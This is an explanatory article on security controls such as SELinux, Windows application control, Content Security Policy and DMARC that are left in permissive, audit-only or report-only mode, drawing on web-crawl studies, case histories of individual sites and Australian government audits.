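# Security controls left in monitoring mode: permissive, audit-only and report-only settings that are never enforced

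## What permissive, audit-only and report-only modes do

Many computer security controls have a monitoring mode, in which they check what programs, web pages or mail senders do against a list of permitted actions and record violations without blocking them. This is called permissive mode in SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux, an access-control system in the Linux kernel), audit mode in Microsoft's application controls for Windows, and report-only mode in Content Security Policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser along with a page. The nearest equivalent in DMARC, a system through which the owner of a mail domain states what should happen to mail forged in its name, is the setting p=none. Administrators generally use this mode to test a new control. They search its records for legitimate activity that it would have blocked, correct the rules and then turn on blocking, although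 many organisations never reach that last step.

All four controls are default-deny, which means they forbid every action not expressly allowed. Older antivirus software instead blocks a list of known bad files and lets everything else run. A default-deny control can stop an attack that nobody has seen before, because the attacker's program isn't on the list of what is allowed, known as the policy. But whoever writes the policy has to foresee every legitimate action. Any action they forget becomes a false block, meaning the control stops legitimate work. The trial in monitoring mode is meant to find these omissions before the control is enforced.

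### Deciding and acting

A default-deny control checks whether its policy allows an action. In enforcement mode, it blocks actions the policy does not allow. In monitoring mode, it makes the same check but lets those actions proceed and records them in a violation log, which shows what enforcement would have blocked.

Suppose an online shop at shop.example writes a Content Security Policy that allows scripts (small programs that run inside a page) only from the shop's own address. The rule is `script-src 'self'`. One of the shop's pages also loads a script from reviews.example to display customer reviews, but nobody thought of that script when drafting the policy.

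The World Wide Web Consortium's draft specification *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2021) gives every policy a "disposition", which is either "enforce" or "report". Before the browser sends a request for a script, it checks the request in the same way against both kinds of policy. It reports any violation, but blocks the request only if the violated policy's disposition is "enforce".

Suppose the shop first sends its policy in the `Content-Security-Policy` header, a line of instructions sent with the page. The browser compares reviews.example with the policy, finds no match and does not fetch the script. The visitor sees a gap where the reviews belong. If the shop has given a reporting address, the browser sends a short report there containing the address of the page, the address of the script, the rule the request broke, the full text of the policy and the disposition "enforce".

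Now the shop sends the same policy in a `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only` header. The browser again finds that the policy doesn't allow reviews.example, but it fetches the script anyway and runs it with the same access as the shop's own code. The reviews appear as normal to the visitor. The owner receives the same report as before, except that the disposition is now "report". If an attacker had inserted the script into the page, the browser would still have run it, and the owner would have found out only afterwards.

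Reporting works only if the shop sets an address for the reports. According to MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*, a reference page for web developers, the header has no effect unless the policy contains a `report-to` instruction. That instruction holds only a name, which a second header, `Reporting-Endpoints`, must link to a web address. If the shop leaves this out, the script still runs and the shop gets no report. At most, a line appears in the developer console of the visitor's browser, where the shop will never see it. MDN also advises sites to include an older instruction, `report-uri`, because some browsers do not yet support `report-to`.

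A site can send both headers at once, so a single page can have one policy enforced and another only monitored. The usual reason, according to http.dev's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only*, is to test a stricter policy in report-only mode while enforcing one that already works. The shop could enforce a policy that allows both its own address and reviews.example while monitoring one that allows only its own address, to find out what dropping the reviews supplier would break.

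### SELinux

SELinux attaches a label to every file and runs every process in a domain, a category with its own permissions. The web server, for instance, runs in the httpd_t domain. The policy lists what each domain may do to objects with each label, and the kernel checks every access against the policy.

SELinux can be enforcing, permissive or disabled. In enforcing mode, the kernel blocks and logs whatever the policy does not allow. Red Hat's *SELinux states and modes* explains that in permissive mode the system still labels objects and logs the actions that the policy would deny, but blocks none of them. When SELinux is disabled, the kernel loads no policy, logs no denials and labels no new files. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* warns that both permissive mode and disabling SELinux prevent it from protecting the system.

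Red Hat Enterprise Linux, the company's commercial version of Linux, installs with SELinux in enforcing mode. A permissive machine of this kind is often one where somebody has stepped back from enforcement, usually to find out why a program was failing, and the "trial" began only then. How long the step back lasts depends on how the administrator took it. The command `setenforce 0` switches the machine to permissive mode until the next restart, after which the configured mode returns by itself. An administrator who instead writes `SELINUX=permissive` in the configuration file has made a change that survives every restart until someone edits the file again. (Files can also pick up wrong labels while a system is permissive, which makes the return harder.)

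According to Red Hat's *Permissive Domains*, administrators once could not make a single domain permissive, so they sometimes made the whole system permissive to investigate one faulty program. Now the command `semanage permissive -a httpd_t` makes only the web server's domain permissive. The kernel still checks what the server does and logs what it would have denied, and every other domain stays under enforcement. Red Hat recommends this for a program that still conflicts with the policy after ordinary adjustments, until someone has investigated further. However, a web server faces the internet, and if an attacker takes it over while its domain is permissive, SELinux will not block anything the attacker does in that domain.

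### Application control on Windows

Windows has two default-deny controls over which programs may run. AppLocker dates from Windows 7, and the newer App Control for Business was formerly called Windows Defender Application Control.

In AppLocker, an administrator can set each group of rules to "Enforce rules", "Audit only" or "Not configured". According to Microsoft's *Using Auditing to Track Which Applications Are Used*, event 8003 in the log means that a file ran but would not have run under enforcement, and event 8004 means that AppLocker blocked the file. "Not configured" is easy to misread because Windows still enforces any existing rules unless another linked group setting overrides it.

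Microsoft describes event 3076 as App Control's main block event for policies in audit mode. It records a file that enforcement would have blocked. Its equivalent for files that are actually blocked is event 3077. An accompanying event, 3089, contains details of the file's digital signature, which an administrator needs to write a rule allowing the file. By default, App Control doesn't log programs that the policy allows, so the log doesn't show how much ordinary activity there was.

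App Control decides whether the policy allows a script, but the program that runs the script, called the script host, acts on that decision. Event 8029 records that a script failed the check while the policy was being enforced, and Microsoft cautions that the host may still run it with restrictions. PowerShell, the main scripting tool on Windows, runs such scripts in a reduced "Constrained Language Mode". Most script hosts from other companies do not check with App Control at all.

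### DMARC

A domain's owner sets its email policy, but the organisations that receive the mail carry it out. The owner publishes the policy as a DMARC record in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of names, and receivers look it up there. DMARC relies on two older checks. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) uses a published list of the servers that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) uses a cryptographic signature on the message. Under the current specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a message passes if at least one of these checks succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the visible "From" line. All other messages fail, so the scheme is default-deny.

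The record's `p` tag expresses what the owner wants done with failing mail:

| Setting | The owner's position on mail that fails the check | Requested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| p=none | No preference | None; the receiver's existing filters apply as before |
| p=quarantine | Suspicious, though possibly genuine | Keep it out of the inbox, for example in the spam folder |
| p=reject | A clear sign that the use of the domain is not valid | Refuse the message |

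Under p=none, a receiver can still run the check, but Herr and Levine say it must not change how it handles mail as a result. A forged invoice in the domain owner's name is therefore stopped only if the receiver's existing spam filter catches it.

Herr and Levine define "Monitoring Mode" more narrowly than is common. The domain must have p=none, and its owner must also be receiving aggregate reports, in which receivers list who has been sending mail under the domain's name. An owner requests these reports with a tag called `rua`, and receivers must not produce them without it. A domain that publishes p=none without a `rua` address therefore gets neither protection nor aggregate reports.

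Enforcement in DMARC is also weaker than in the other three controls. The receiver decides what happens to a message, and the specification tells receivers not to reject one solely because the sender's domain has p=reject. Without other evidence, they should treat the message as if the setting were quarantine. The reason is that forwarding can make genuine mail fail the check, for example when a mailing list passes on a member's message. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers follow such advice and that list mail often gets rejected anyway.

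Until 2026, an owner could also use the `pct` tag to ask receivers to apply the policy to only a percentage of failing mail. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) lists `pct` among the deprecated tags. Owners can now use a simpler test flag, `t=y`, to move gradually to a stricter policy. It lowers the requested treatment by one level, from reject to quarantine or from quarantine to none, and does not change the reports.

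### From draft to enforcement

The published instructions for these controls prescribe much the same steps in the same order: draft a policy, monitor it, correct the problems found in the log, and enforce it. W3C describes developers who deploy a report-only policy based on their best estimate of how their site behaves, watch for violation reports, and start enforcing a policy once they are confident.

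If the shop wants the reviews from reviews.example, the owner adds that host to the policy. If the script is left over from a supplier the shop dropped years ago, the owner deletes it from the page. Either change stops the reports about reviews.example. When the remaining reports concern nothing the shop needs, the owner renames the header, and the browser starts blocking anything the policy doesn't allow.

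On Windows, correcting the policy is partly mechanical. Microsoft's *Use audit events to create App Control policy rules* shows how administrators turn logged events into new rules and merge them with the existing policy. Microsoft's *Enforce Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policies* covers the next stage, using a fictional healthcare company whose administrator is ready to enforce when the only remaining audit events are ones she expects. She copies the audit policy and deletes rule option 3, the audit mode setting, from the copy. If she also gives the copy a new ID, she can run the enforced version alongside the audit version and continue tightening the audit version. For the first group of machines, Microsoft strongly recommends an option that switches the policy back to audit mode if it blocks a driver the computer needs to start. She can remove that option once the first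 group has run without trouble.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2022) advises organisations to consider using audit mode before enforcing application control, although its own worked example goes straight to enforcement.

DMARC takes the longest preparation. The owner sets up SPF, DKIM and a mailbox for reports before publishing a record, then starts at p=none, because almost any organisation has overlooked a server or an outside company that sends mail on its behalf. Before asking for enforcement, Herr and Levine require the owner to fix every legitimate stream of mail that fails, and they warn that this may take many months of reports. They advise against p=reject for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. An owner who still wants p=reject for such a domain should first spend at least a month at p=none and just as long at p=quarantine.

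The instructions set different conditions for switching to enforcement. Red Hat's procedure for a machine that previously had SELinux disabled has the plainest condition, which is that there are no denials. Anyone can check that, although a busy machine may never meet it. Microsoft's condition is that none of the remaining events is unexpected, W3C's is that the developers are confident, and DMARC's is that the domain owner is satisfied that all of its mail authenticates properly. Those three are judgements that somebody has to be willing to make. None of the procedures sets a deadline, and the only periods they include, DMARC's month at each stage, are minimums. Nobody has a reason to hurry either, because a control in monitoring mode breaks nothing and users don't complain about it.

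### How the log departs from what enforcement would do

The sequence relies on the violation log to show what would happen under enforcement. The log is fairly reliable for the first violation but less so for what follows, because the program continues after an action that enforcement would have blocked.

In the standard example, from Red Hat, a program tries to read a directory that SELinux policy doesn't allow it to read. In enforcing mode, the kernel refuses, the program stops, and the log contains one denial. In permissive mode, SELinux logs the same denial but lets the program go on to read the files inside, which produces further denials. Red Hat also says that permissive mode logs only the first of a series of identical denials. Both statements can be true if the denials for the files differ from one another. The number of entries in a permissive log therefore doesn't measure how often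 a program would have failed or how many separate faults an administrator would have to fix.

Permissive mode can help someone repairing a policy, because a single run can show the whole series of problems. Under enforcement, problems appear one at a time, since the program has to get past the first before it can hit the second.

The effect is similar on the shop's page. Suppose the reviews script loads another script from a tracking company. Under the report-only header, the owner receives reports about two unlisted hosts. Under the enforcing header, the owner receives only one, because the reviews script is blocked before it can load the tracker. An owner who reads the report-only log as a list of things that enforcement would break will count the tracker as a separate problem, even though blocking the reviews script also stops the tracker.

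Other violations never reach the log. Script hosts that do not consult App Control leave no log entries in audit or enforcement mode. MDN notes that browsers ignore the Content Security Policy directive `sandbox` in a report-only header, so a site cannot test it this way. Some email receivers reject a message on the SPF check alone, before they see the "From" line. Herr and Levine point out that such messages never appear in DMARC reports, and some of them may be genuine mail with a valid DKIM signature that DMARC would have passed. Receivers are also not required to send reports.

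The log can also overstate what enforcement would break. An App Control entry for a PowerShell script records that the script would have failed the policy check, but under enforcement PowerShell would still have run it in its restricted mode, and a simple script might have worked as before. The trial is still useful, but some effects of enforcement appear only once it is turned on, which is a good argument for Microsoft's practice of starting with a small group of machines.

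### Stalled rollouts and deliberate detection

When a control has been in monitoring mode for three years, the rollout may have stalled, with someone starting a trial and never deciding whether to enforce the control or withdraw it. Or someone may have deliberately chosen to use the control only for detection. The setting is the same in both cases.

There can be good reasons to leave a control in monitoring mode. One of W3C's goals for Content Security Policy is to give developers reports that help them detect flaws attackers are exploiting, and these reports are useful whether or not the browser blocks anything. Microsoft presents AppLocker's "Audit only" setting partly as a way to find out which applications people in an organisation use. The DMARC specification supports a university's decision not to publish p=reject if its staff rely on mailing lists, although that advice still allows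 p=quarantine. An organisation may also monitor a strict policy permanently while enforcing another, which does not mean its rollout has stalled. Permissive mode is harder to justify in SELinux, since Red Hat does not recommend it for production systems and describes it as an aid to developing and debugging policies.

By the time a report on a malicious script reaches the shop, however, the script has already run in a customer's browser. The report is therefore useful only if a person or a system reads it soon and can act on it. An organisation that chose detection should be able to name who reads the log and what they do when an entry looks wrong. If it can't, the control is in practice a stalled rollout, whatever the intention was. If the reporting address is also missing, there is no log to read.

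Anyone can look up a site's headers or a domain's DMARC record, which also shows whether the owner has asked for reports. Outsiders can't see whether anyone reads those reports or whether the owner ever meant to move to enforcement. A survey that counts report-only headers and p=none records therefore doesn't separate stalled deployments from deliberate ones.

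## How many websites and mail domains stay in monitoring mode

Researchers have counted hundreds of thousands of Content Security Policy headers and DMARC records because both are public. Only people inside an organisation can see its SELinux or Windows settings, so the large counts are all of websites and mail domains. Most of these counts were taken on a single day. They measure how many sites and domains are in monitoring mode, but not how long they have been in it or how many later move to enforcement.

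Finding out how many sites stay in monitoring mode requires following the same sites for years. Roth, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Security Policy?*, did this with the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages that also keeps the headers sent with each page. They chose the 10,000 archived sites with the best average rank among those that were in the top 50,000 by popularity at some point in every month from January 2012 to December 2018. They then read these sites' headers day by day, from more than ten million archived copies.

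The average site had an archived copy for 1,031 of the 2,557 days, and the researchers filled each gap with the last copy before it. They also compared 38,129 of the copies with those in a second archive, Common Crawl, and found that 1.9% disagreed. The data is good enough to follow a policy that lasted for months, but a trial of a few days could easily fall into a gap, and the site would then appear to have gone straight to enforcement.

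### What became of 449 trials

A Content Security Policy can restrict where a page's scripts and other content come from, tell the browser to load everything over encrypted connections, and control framing, meaning which other sites may display the page inside their own. Without framing control, an attacker can put an invisible copy of a bank's page over a harmless-looking button and trick visitors into clicking on something at the bank. Requiring encryption and controlling framing take one line each and rarely break much. Restricting content, the original purpose, is harder because the owner has to list every legitimate source.

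Roth and colleagues found 449 sites that had tested a content-restricting policy in report-only mode at some point. This is what the sites did afterwards:

| Outcome by the end of 2018 | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced a policy that restricts content | 130 | 29% |
| Enforced a policy for encryption or framing only | 86 | 19% |
| Never enforced any policy | 233 | 52% |

Of the 86 sites in the middle row, 79 had also been testing rules for encryption or framing. They enforced these easier rules and dropped the others.

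Roth and colleagues give two figures for sites that never enforced anything. Their analysis counts 233 of 449, but their introduction and discussion say 251, or 56%, and they don't explain the difference. The 233 is safer to use because it and the 216 sites that enforced something add up to 449. *Fetch Me If You Can* (Bernardo, Ploner and colleagues, 2026), a study of a different web control, cites only the 56%.

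The 130 is more relevant than either of the other figures to whether trials lead to enforcement. About seven in ten sites that tried out a restriction on content never enforced one during the study.

That share is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because the count stops in December 2018 and a site that began its trial that autumn is counted as a failure after a few months. The number of sites with an enforced policy on scripts rose from 27 in 2014 to 478 in 2018, and if trials grew at a similar pace, a large part of the 449 had started recently. Roth and colleagues don't divide the 449 by starting date, so nobody can correct for this from the published figures.

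In another respect the share is too high, because the 130 includes every site that ever enforced a content policy, even if the policy was very loose or the site soon withdrew it.

The 233 sites include both finished trials and stalled rollouts, in unknown proportions. A site that read its reports, concluded that the policy was unworkable and removed the header had finished its trial, while one that left the header in place and forgot about it had stalled. Roth and colleagues describe some of the sites that dropped content restriction as failing gracefully, because they learned from the reports, before anything broke, that enforcement would break the site. Across the whole sample, 294 sites had used Content Security Policy in either mode for at least a day and had no policy left in the final month, and 79 of those had used it for a year or more.

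### Airbnb, ResearchGate and AliExpress

Roth and colleagues also used the archive to reconstruct individual rollouts, which were messier than the step from monitoring to enforcement described in the published instructions.

Airbnb sent its first report-only policy on 12 November 2014, which permitted scripts from 17 listed sites. By 27 March 2015 the list had grown to 21. The next day Airbnb replaced the list with a rule allowing scripts from any site that uses HTTPS (encrypted web connections), which an attacker can set up as easily as anyone else. Airbnb made some more changes, enforced the policy on 1 May, changed it three more times, and switched it off on 9 May.

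Airbnb restored the policy on 22 May 2015 and changed it 222 times over the next two and a half years, always to add or remove hashes. A hash is a fingerprint of an inline script, which is written directly into the page, and must be replaced whenever someone edits the script. Throughout that period, the policy still allowed scripts from any HTTPS address, so the researchers judged that it did nothing to prevent the injection of hostile content.

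In December 2017 Airbnb started again in report-only mode with a limited list of sources. It enforced a limited list on 13 January 2018 but fell back to allowing every HTTPS address three days later. It then revised the report-only version another 29 times. On 13 March 2018, three years and four months after the first trial, it enforced a limited list that lasted to the end of the study. The final list had 33 sites.

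Airbnb switched its policy from monitoring to enforcement in May 2015, so a crawler visiting the site on any day in 2016 would have recorded an enforced policy. Judged by what the policy blocked, however, the trial did not end until March 2018. Any other site that started after the summer of 2015 and moved at Airbnb's pace would not have finished before the study ended.

Roth and colleagues tried to find out why Airbnb had to keep changing its list. New content on the start page explained 10 of the 106 changes. Content on pages linked directly from it explained another 15, and checking those pages took 106,090 requests to the archive. The causes of the other 81 were presumably deeper in the site or in scripts that load further scripts, where an owner would also have trouble finding them.

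ResearchGate, a network on which scientists share papers, went the other way, from enforcement to monitoring. It enforced its policy first, and the archive shows 29 different attempts to get a working version. On 13 September 2018 it moved to report-only mode, and on 27 November it removed the policy. Somebody who looked at the site that October could have mistaken report-only mode for the start of a trial. Another site, zaycev.net, had used a policy since September 2015. It made three hurried-looking changes in one week of April 2018 and then dropped the policy without first moving to report-only mode.

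The online marketplace AliExpress began testing a policy in report-only mode in September 2015, then loosened it to allow up to 35 sites, along with inline scripts and `eval`, a function that runs text as code. In June 2016 it switched to a report-only policy that allowed content from anywhere. The only policy it later enforced required browsers to fetch everything over encrypted connections.

The website of AARP, an American association for older people, is the case that looks most like a stalled rollout. In November 2017 the association tried for a month to run aarp.org without inline scripts and `eval`, then allowed both again. A year later that loosened policy was still in report-only mode, while the site enforced a separate policy for framing.

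Outside suppliers seem to explain many of these reversals. Roth and colleagues studied 63 sites that had enforced a content policy for at least a month and then abandoned it. When they reopened the archived pages in a browser, they found content that violated the policy on 15 sites, and code from another company was at least partly responsible on nine of those. They found no violations on the other 48, but on 25 of them the list of outside sources had kept growing before the site abandoned the policy. This evidence is indirect because archived pages don't show why a site dropped its policy, though operators the researchers later surveyed also complained of complexity. A few large sites, including GitHub and Pinterest, kept enforcing a content policy and continued to tighten it.

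### Most sites skip the trial

Roth and colleagues counted 1,233 sites that enforced a policy on at least one day, far more than the 449 trials. Only 216 of the enforcing sites, about 18%, had first tested a content-restricting policy in report-only mode. Even fewer ever sent both headers together.

The gap between enforced and report-only Content Security Policies has since widened. Helme (2026), a security researcher who has crawled the million most popular websites for a decade, published results for 13 June 2026, when 819,002 sites responded. Of these, 170,057 (21%) sent an enforced policy and 9,979 (1.2%) sent a report-only one, a ratio of about 17 to one. His first crawl, in August 2015, found 1,365 enforced policies and 211 report-only ones, a ratio of about 6.5 to one.

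Two newer headers are also enforced far more often than they are left in report-only mode. Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy limits what a page can do with windows that open it, and Helme found it enforced on 97,929 sites and in report-only mode on 1,553. Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy limits which files from other sites a page may embed, and he found it enforced on 54,459 sites and in report-only mode on 1,550.

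By these figures, few websites enter monitoring mode, so few can stay in it. But Helme's crawler loads only home pages, so a shop that is testing a policy only on its checkout page is not among the 9,979. Helme notes that many customers of his company, Report URI, which collects violation reports for websites, have policies only on sensitive pages such as accounts and payments.

In September 2019, Roth and colleagues visited 1,202 sites with a policy on the home page and sampled ten further pages on each. The same policy seemed to apply throughout on 1,024 of the sites (85%), so the home page is a fair guide to sites that have a policy there. The check did not cover sites that have a policy only on inner pages, and those might well be more carefully run.

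Many sites also don't need a trial. Enforcing a policy that only asks for encrypted connections carries little risk, and sometimes the site's owner never made a decision about the policy. A small-business owner who uses a site builder has probably never heard of the Content Security Policy header, but the Web Almanac's *Security* chapter for 2025, part of a yearly survey of how websites are built, found it on 96% of the sites made with GoDaddy's Website Builder and on practically every LiveJournal page.

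The survey found a policy on 21.9% of sites overall, up from 18.5% a year earlier. This is close to Helme's share, though the survey used a different crawl. Its text gives no figure for report-only headers.

Roth and colleagues suspect that skipping the trial is one of the main reasons enforced policies are so loose, because developers who enforce an untested policy then choose a working site over a secure one. That is plausible, but the connection could also run the other way, since someone who writes a policy loose enough to break nothing has nothing to test. Header counts don't show which is more common. Either way, the number of enforced policies is a poor measure of how many sites are protected.

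### Enforced policies that allow nearly everything

The shop in the earlier example had the rule `script-src 'self'`. If some of its pages also contained inline scripts, such as one that opens the menu, the rule would block those too. The owner could get the menu working again by adding a keyword, making the rule `script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline'`. But suppose an attacker then posts a product review with a script hidden in the text, and a fault in the shop's software copies the review into the page unchanged. The browser runs the attacker's script because the rule now allows inline scripts. Content Security Policy was invented mainly to stop this kind of attack, known as cross-site scripting.

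The header is in enforcement mode all along, but the shop is worse off than it would be with the strict rule in report-only mode. The attacker's script would run either way, but because the loose rule allows it, the browser has no violation to report. With the strict rule, the owner would at least have received a report.

Policies like this are typical. In December 2018, 1,032 of the sites that Roth and colleagues followed enforced some policy, and 421 of them tried to restrict scripts, but 378 of those (90%) used `unsafe-inline` without any of the finer permissions that would have overridden it. Other sites allowed every HTTPS address, as Airbnb did.

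One reason was that the policy language of the time had no way to approve individual event handlers, the small pieces of code that many pages attach directly to buttons and links. Nearly half of the 378 sites had event handlers on the start page alone. Their owners had to either rewrite the pages or keep the keyword.

Only 40 of the 10,000 sites adopted a script policy that avoided both weaknesses and was still in force at the end of 2018. Sixteen of the 40 were adult sites with identical lists of sources. Their operators removed the event handlers from one site, saw that the policy worked, and then did the same on the others at intervals of a week or two. Seven other sites tried a strict policy but weakened or withdrew it within days.

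Helme found `unsafe-inline` in 46.8% of enforced policies in June 2026, and the Web Almanac found it in 92%. Helme divides by all policies, including the many that don't mention scripts, while the Web Almanac divides only by policies that contain a `script-src` rule. The Web Almanac's figure is the better guide to how often sites that set out to control scripts still include `unsafe-inline`, and it is close to Roth and colleagues' 2018 figure.

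Both numbers overstate the problem somewhat, because browsers sometimes ignore `unsafe-inline`. A site can put a nonce, a random value that changes with each visit, in its policy and on every genuine script. Modern browsers then run only the inline scripts that carry the nonce, and `unsafe-inline` stays in the header for older browsers. Helme found nonces in 24.7% of policies, and the Web Almanac found them in about 20% of those with a script rule. Roth and colleagues found them on 5% of the sites that restricted scripts in 2018. Nonces have become more common, but most script policies are still open to the attack in the shop's reviews.

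Of the six most common Content Security Policy headers listed in the Web Almanac, five deal only with encryption, framing or both, and don't attempt to control scripts. These five make up 54% of the policies on mobile pages. They work as intended, so it would be unfair to call them failed rollouts. But a site that uses one is still included in every count of Content Security Policy adoption, even though it has no default-deny control over its scripts.

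On mobile pages, 87% of Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy headers have the value `unsafe-none`, which permits everything and has the same effect as sending no header.

Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, the company's own reading of Helme's crawl, argues that site owners with loose policies are acting rationally when they keep `unsafe-inline`. Nearly every policy starts with the keyword, it says, because removing it requires knowing every inline script on every page, and a wrong guess breaks the site. The company recommends running a stricter policy in report-only mode and learning from the reports, but it sells the service that collects such reports, so its advice warrants some caution.

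But Helme's data do support the diagnosis. Only 8,134 of the enforced policies, or 4.8%, have reporting turned on. For the rest, browsers don't notify the site's owners when the policy blocks something, whether an attack or a customer's payment form, so the owners would have to rely on complaints.

### Mail domains at p=none

Hardly any websites are in report-only mode, but about half of the mail domains that publish a DMARC record are at p=none, DMARC's monitoring mode.

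Hu and Wang (2018) made the earliest of the large counts here. For *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, they looked up the records of the million most popular domains on the Alexa list in January and October 2017. Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022) scanned about 246 million domains, popular or not, for *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, a technical report for the European Commission. Helme added DMARC to his crawl for the 2026 edition.

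| Count | Domains covered | Valid or readable DMARC records | p=none | p=quarantine | p=reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Wang, January 2017 | Alexa top million | 30,594 | 76.3% | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Hu and Wang, October 2017 | Alexa top million | 45,580 | 77.6% | 10.1% | 12.3% |
| Bayer and colleagues, second quarter of 2021 | About 246 million domains | 8,129,795 | 49.7% | 11.2% | 37.1% |
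| Helme, June 2026 | 819,002 responding sites from the Tranco top million | 398,597 | 51.4% | 25.1% | 23.4% |

In 2017 the domains at p=none included well-known ones. Hu and Wang list apple.com, ebay.com, salesforce.com and nytimes.com among them, while google.com, paypal.com and microsoft.com were already at p=reject. When Hu and Wang sent forged messages to accounts at 35 popular email providers, 33 delivered some of them to the inbox under certain conditions. One condition that helped was a forged sender whose domain had a weak DMARC policy, such as p=none, or no policy at all.

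The p=none share falls from three quarters to a half down the column, but the rows describe different populations, so the drop may not show progress. Bayer and colleagues covered nearly every domain they could find, and only 3.3% of those had a record. Many of these domains may never send mail. Their owners can go straight to p=reject without a trial because they have no legitimate mail to lose, which might partly explain why p=reject is so much more common in that row than in the others.

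The two lists of popular sites are closer to each other, but even they don't show whether old records moved to enforcement. Helme found 398,597 records where Hu and Wang had found 45,580, so at least 353,000 of his, close to nine in ten, must belong to domains that weren't in their count. Most of the fall from 78% to 51% could have come from newcomers choosing stricter policies than the early adopters, even if the early adopters never changed theirs. It could also have come from early adopters finishing their trials while newcomers began at p=none.

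In the nine months between Hu and Wang's two scans, the number of valid records rose by 14,986. Four fifths of that net growth (12,027) was at p=none, where the published instructions tell owners to begin. The number of domains at p=quarantine or p=reject also grew, from 7,258 to 10,217, but the share at p=none still rose slightly. When adoption is rising quickly, a high share at p=none may mean mainly that many owners have just started.

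A single crawl can't support Report URI's statement that the 51.4% "never left monitor-only mode". Some of these domains may have published their first record a month before the crawl. Others may have tried p=quarantine, lost genuine mail and returned to monitoring, as ResearchGate did with its web policy. Others may be partway through the months of preparation that Herr and Levine describe.

Counting domains by `p` tag alone can also miss some that are only monitoring. Such counts list a domain as quarantine even if the test flag `t=y`, or the old `pct` tag set to zero, leaves it in effect at p=none. They also don't show how many domains at p=none have asked for reports.

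Dated records for individual domains would answer most of this. Helme publishes his raw data every day, so someone could trace each of the 9,979 report-only headers back to find out how long the trial has run, much as Roth and colleagues did with the archive. His DMARC series is too short for this, because his reports didn't cover mail records before 2026. Email will have no figure comparable to the 130 out of 449 sites until someone follows the same mail domains for several years.

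## SELinux and application control inside organisations

The evidence on SELinux and Windows application control comes from people with access to an organisation's machines, such as government auditors, compliance inspectors and administrators who ask a vendor for help. The most detailed public evidence is from Australia, where federal agencies have had to use application control since April 2013. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which reports to Parliament, has tested several groups of these agencies since then.

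Application control, which the Australian rules called by its older name, "application whitelisting", was one of the "Top Four" measures against intrusions, along with patching applications, patching operating systems and limiting administrator accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that drew up the list, advised that the four together would prevent at least 85% of targeted intrusions. Agencies had until mid-2014 to fully implement all four.

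### The calculator test

For ANAO's *Cyber Attacks* (2014), auditors examined seven agencies, including the tax office, the customs service and the foreign ministry, as they stood at the end of November 2013. They used a script to extract settings from desktops and servers. They also tried to get round the whitelisting rules by copying the Windows calculator into various folders, such as a user's temporary directory, and starting it from there. The copy ran at four of the seven agencies. Most of the agencies' rules approved programs by folder, so an enforced whitelist should have blocked it.

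This test can't distinguish a whitelist in audit mode from no whitelist, because the calculator opens either way and audit mode only adds an entry to the violation log. The auditors could tell the two apart because they had also read the settings. Six of the seven agencies used AppLocker, and they had commonly started it in audit mode to work out their policy. Two of the seven were still in audit mode, two were moving to Windows 7 and had only partly deployed the control, and three were blocking unlisted programs. The four agencies where the calculator ran were probably the two in audit mode and the two still deploying, although ANAO doesn't confirm this. It also doesn't say which agency had which weakness, to avoid disclosing sensitive information about their systems.

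According to the summary of ANAO's *Cyber Attacks*, both agencies in audit mode "immediately rectified this shortcoming". If they could switch so quickly, they probably didn't have many false blocks left to fix, though they may also have accepted some breakage because an auditor was watching. The report doesn't describe how the change affected their staff or how long they had been in audit mode. Either agency could have been in the middle of a real trial, since the government's deadline was still seven months away.

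ANAO graded each requirement in the audit on a five-step scale, from a control that is absent to one that is in place and regularly maintained, with no step for a control that only logs. On the requirement to deny software by default, three agencies got the top grade. Of the other four, one was still implementing the control, one had an exemption from its head, and two had neither the control nor an exemption. Two of those four agencies were running AppLocker and collecting its logs, but the grades don't show this.

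Enforcement was also incomplete in ways that the AppLocker setting wouldn't show. AppLocker depends on a Windows service called Application Identity, and if someone stops that service, AppLocker no longer blocks programs, even when it is set to enforce. Only three of the six agencies that used AppLocker had effective measures to prevent this. The auditors also ran unapproved programs from USB drives and CDs.

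Four agencies had no controls restricting their system administrators to whitelisted programs. They cited a lack of time and resources, and told the auditors that they trained these staff in security and monitored their activity. In effect, they chose to detect violations instead of blocking them on the accounts where a malicious program could do the most damage. ANAO concluded that this monitoring wasn't effective.

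### What the later audits recorded

Four later audits covered the same measures. The audit of 2016–17 returned to three of the original seven agencies.

| Audit | Agencies assessed | Met all of the Top Four | Findings on whitelisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 7 | 0 | Three blocked unlisted programs on desktops, two only logged them, two were still deploying |
| 2015–16 | 4 | 2 | All four had it on desktops, two on servers |
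| 2016–17 | 3 | 1 | One had implemented it effectively |
| 2017–18 | 3 | 1 | One had implemented it effectively |
| 2020–21 | 7 | 0 | Less technical detail published than before |

In the first four audits, agencies passed four of 17 assessments, or 24%. ANAO gives the same percentage in its 2020–21 report for its audits since 2014.

Only the first audit counts agencies in audit mode. The next three don't mention audit mode in their whitelisting findings, so readers usually can't tell whether an agency that failed had a control that only logged or no control at all. Even a pass can be unclear. In *Cyber Resilience*, the audit of 2015–16, ANAO credited all four agencies with whitelisting on their desktops, but iTnews complained at the time, in *The ANAO's application whitelisting audit is murky*, that the details of how the auditors measured this were vague.

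Two of the four agencies in that audit had no whitelisting on their servers and were instead introducing a system that collects and analyses security logs from many machines. ANAO accepted that such a system reduces the risk but said it does not replace the protection of a whitelist.

The auditors also found that agencies weren't periodically checking their rules for programs they no longer used. One agency did have a way to keep its whitelist up to date when software changed. Anyone requesting a system change had to tick a box if it would add, update or remove an application, so the people maintaining the whitelist knew before the new software arrived.

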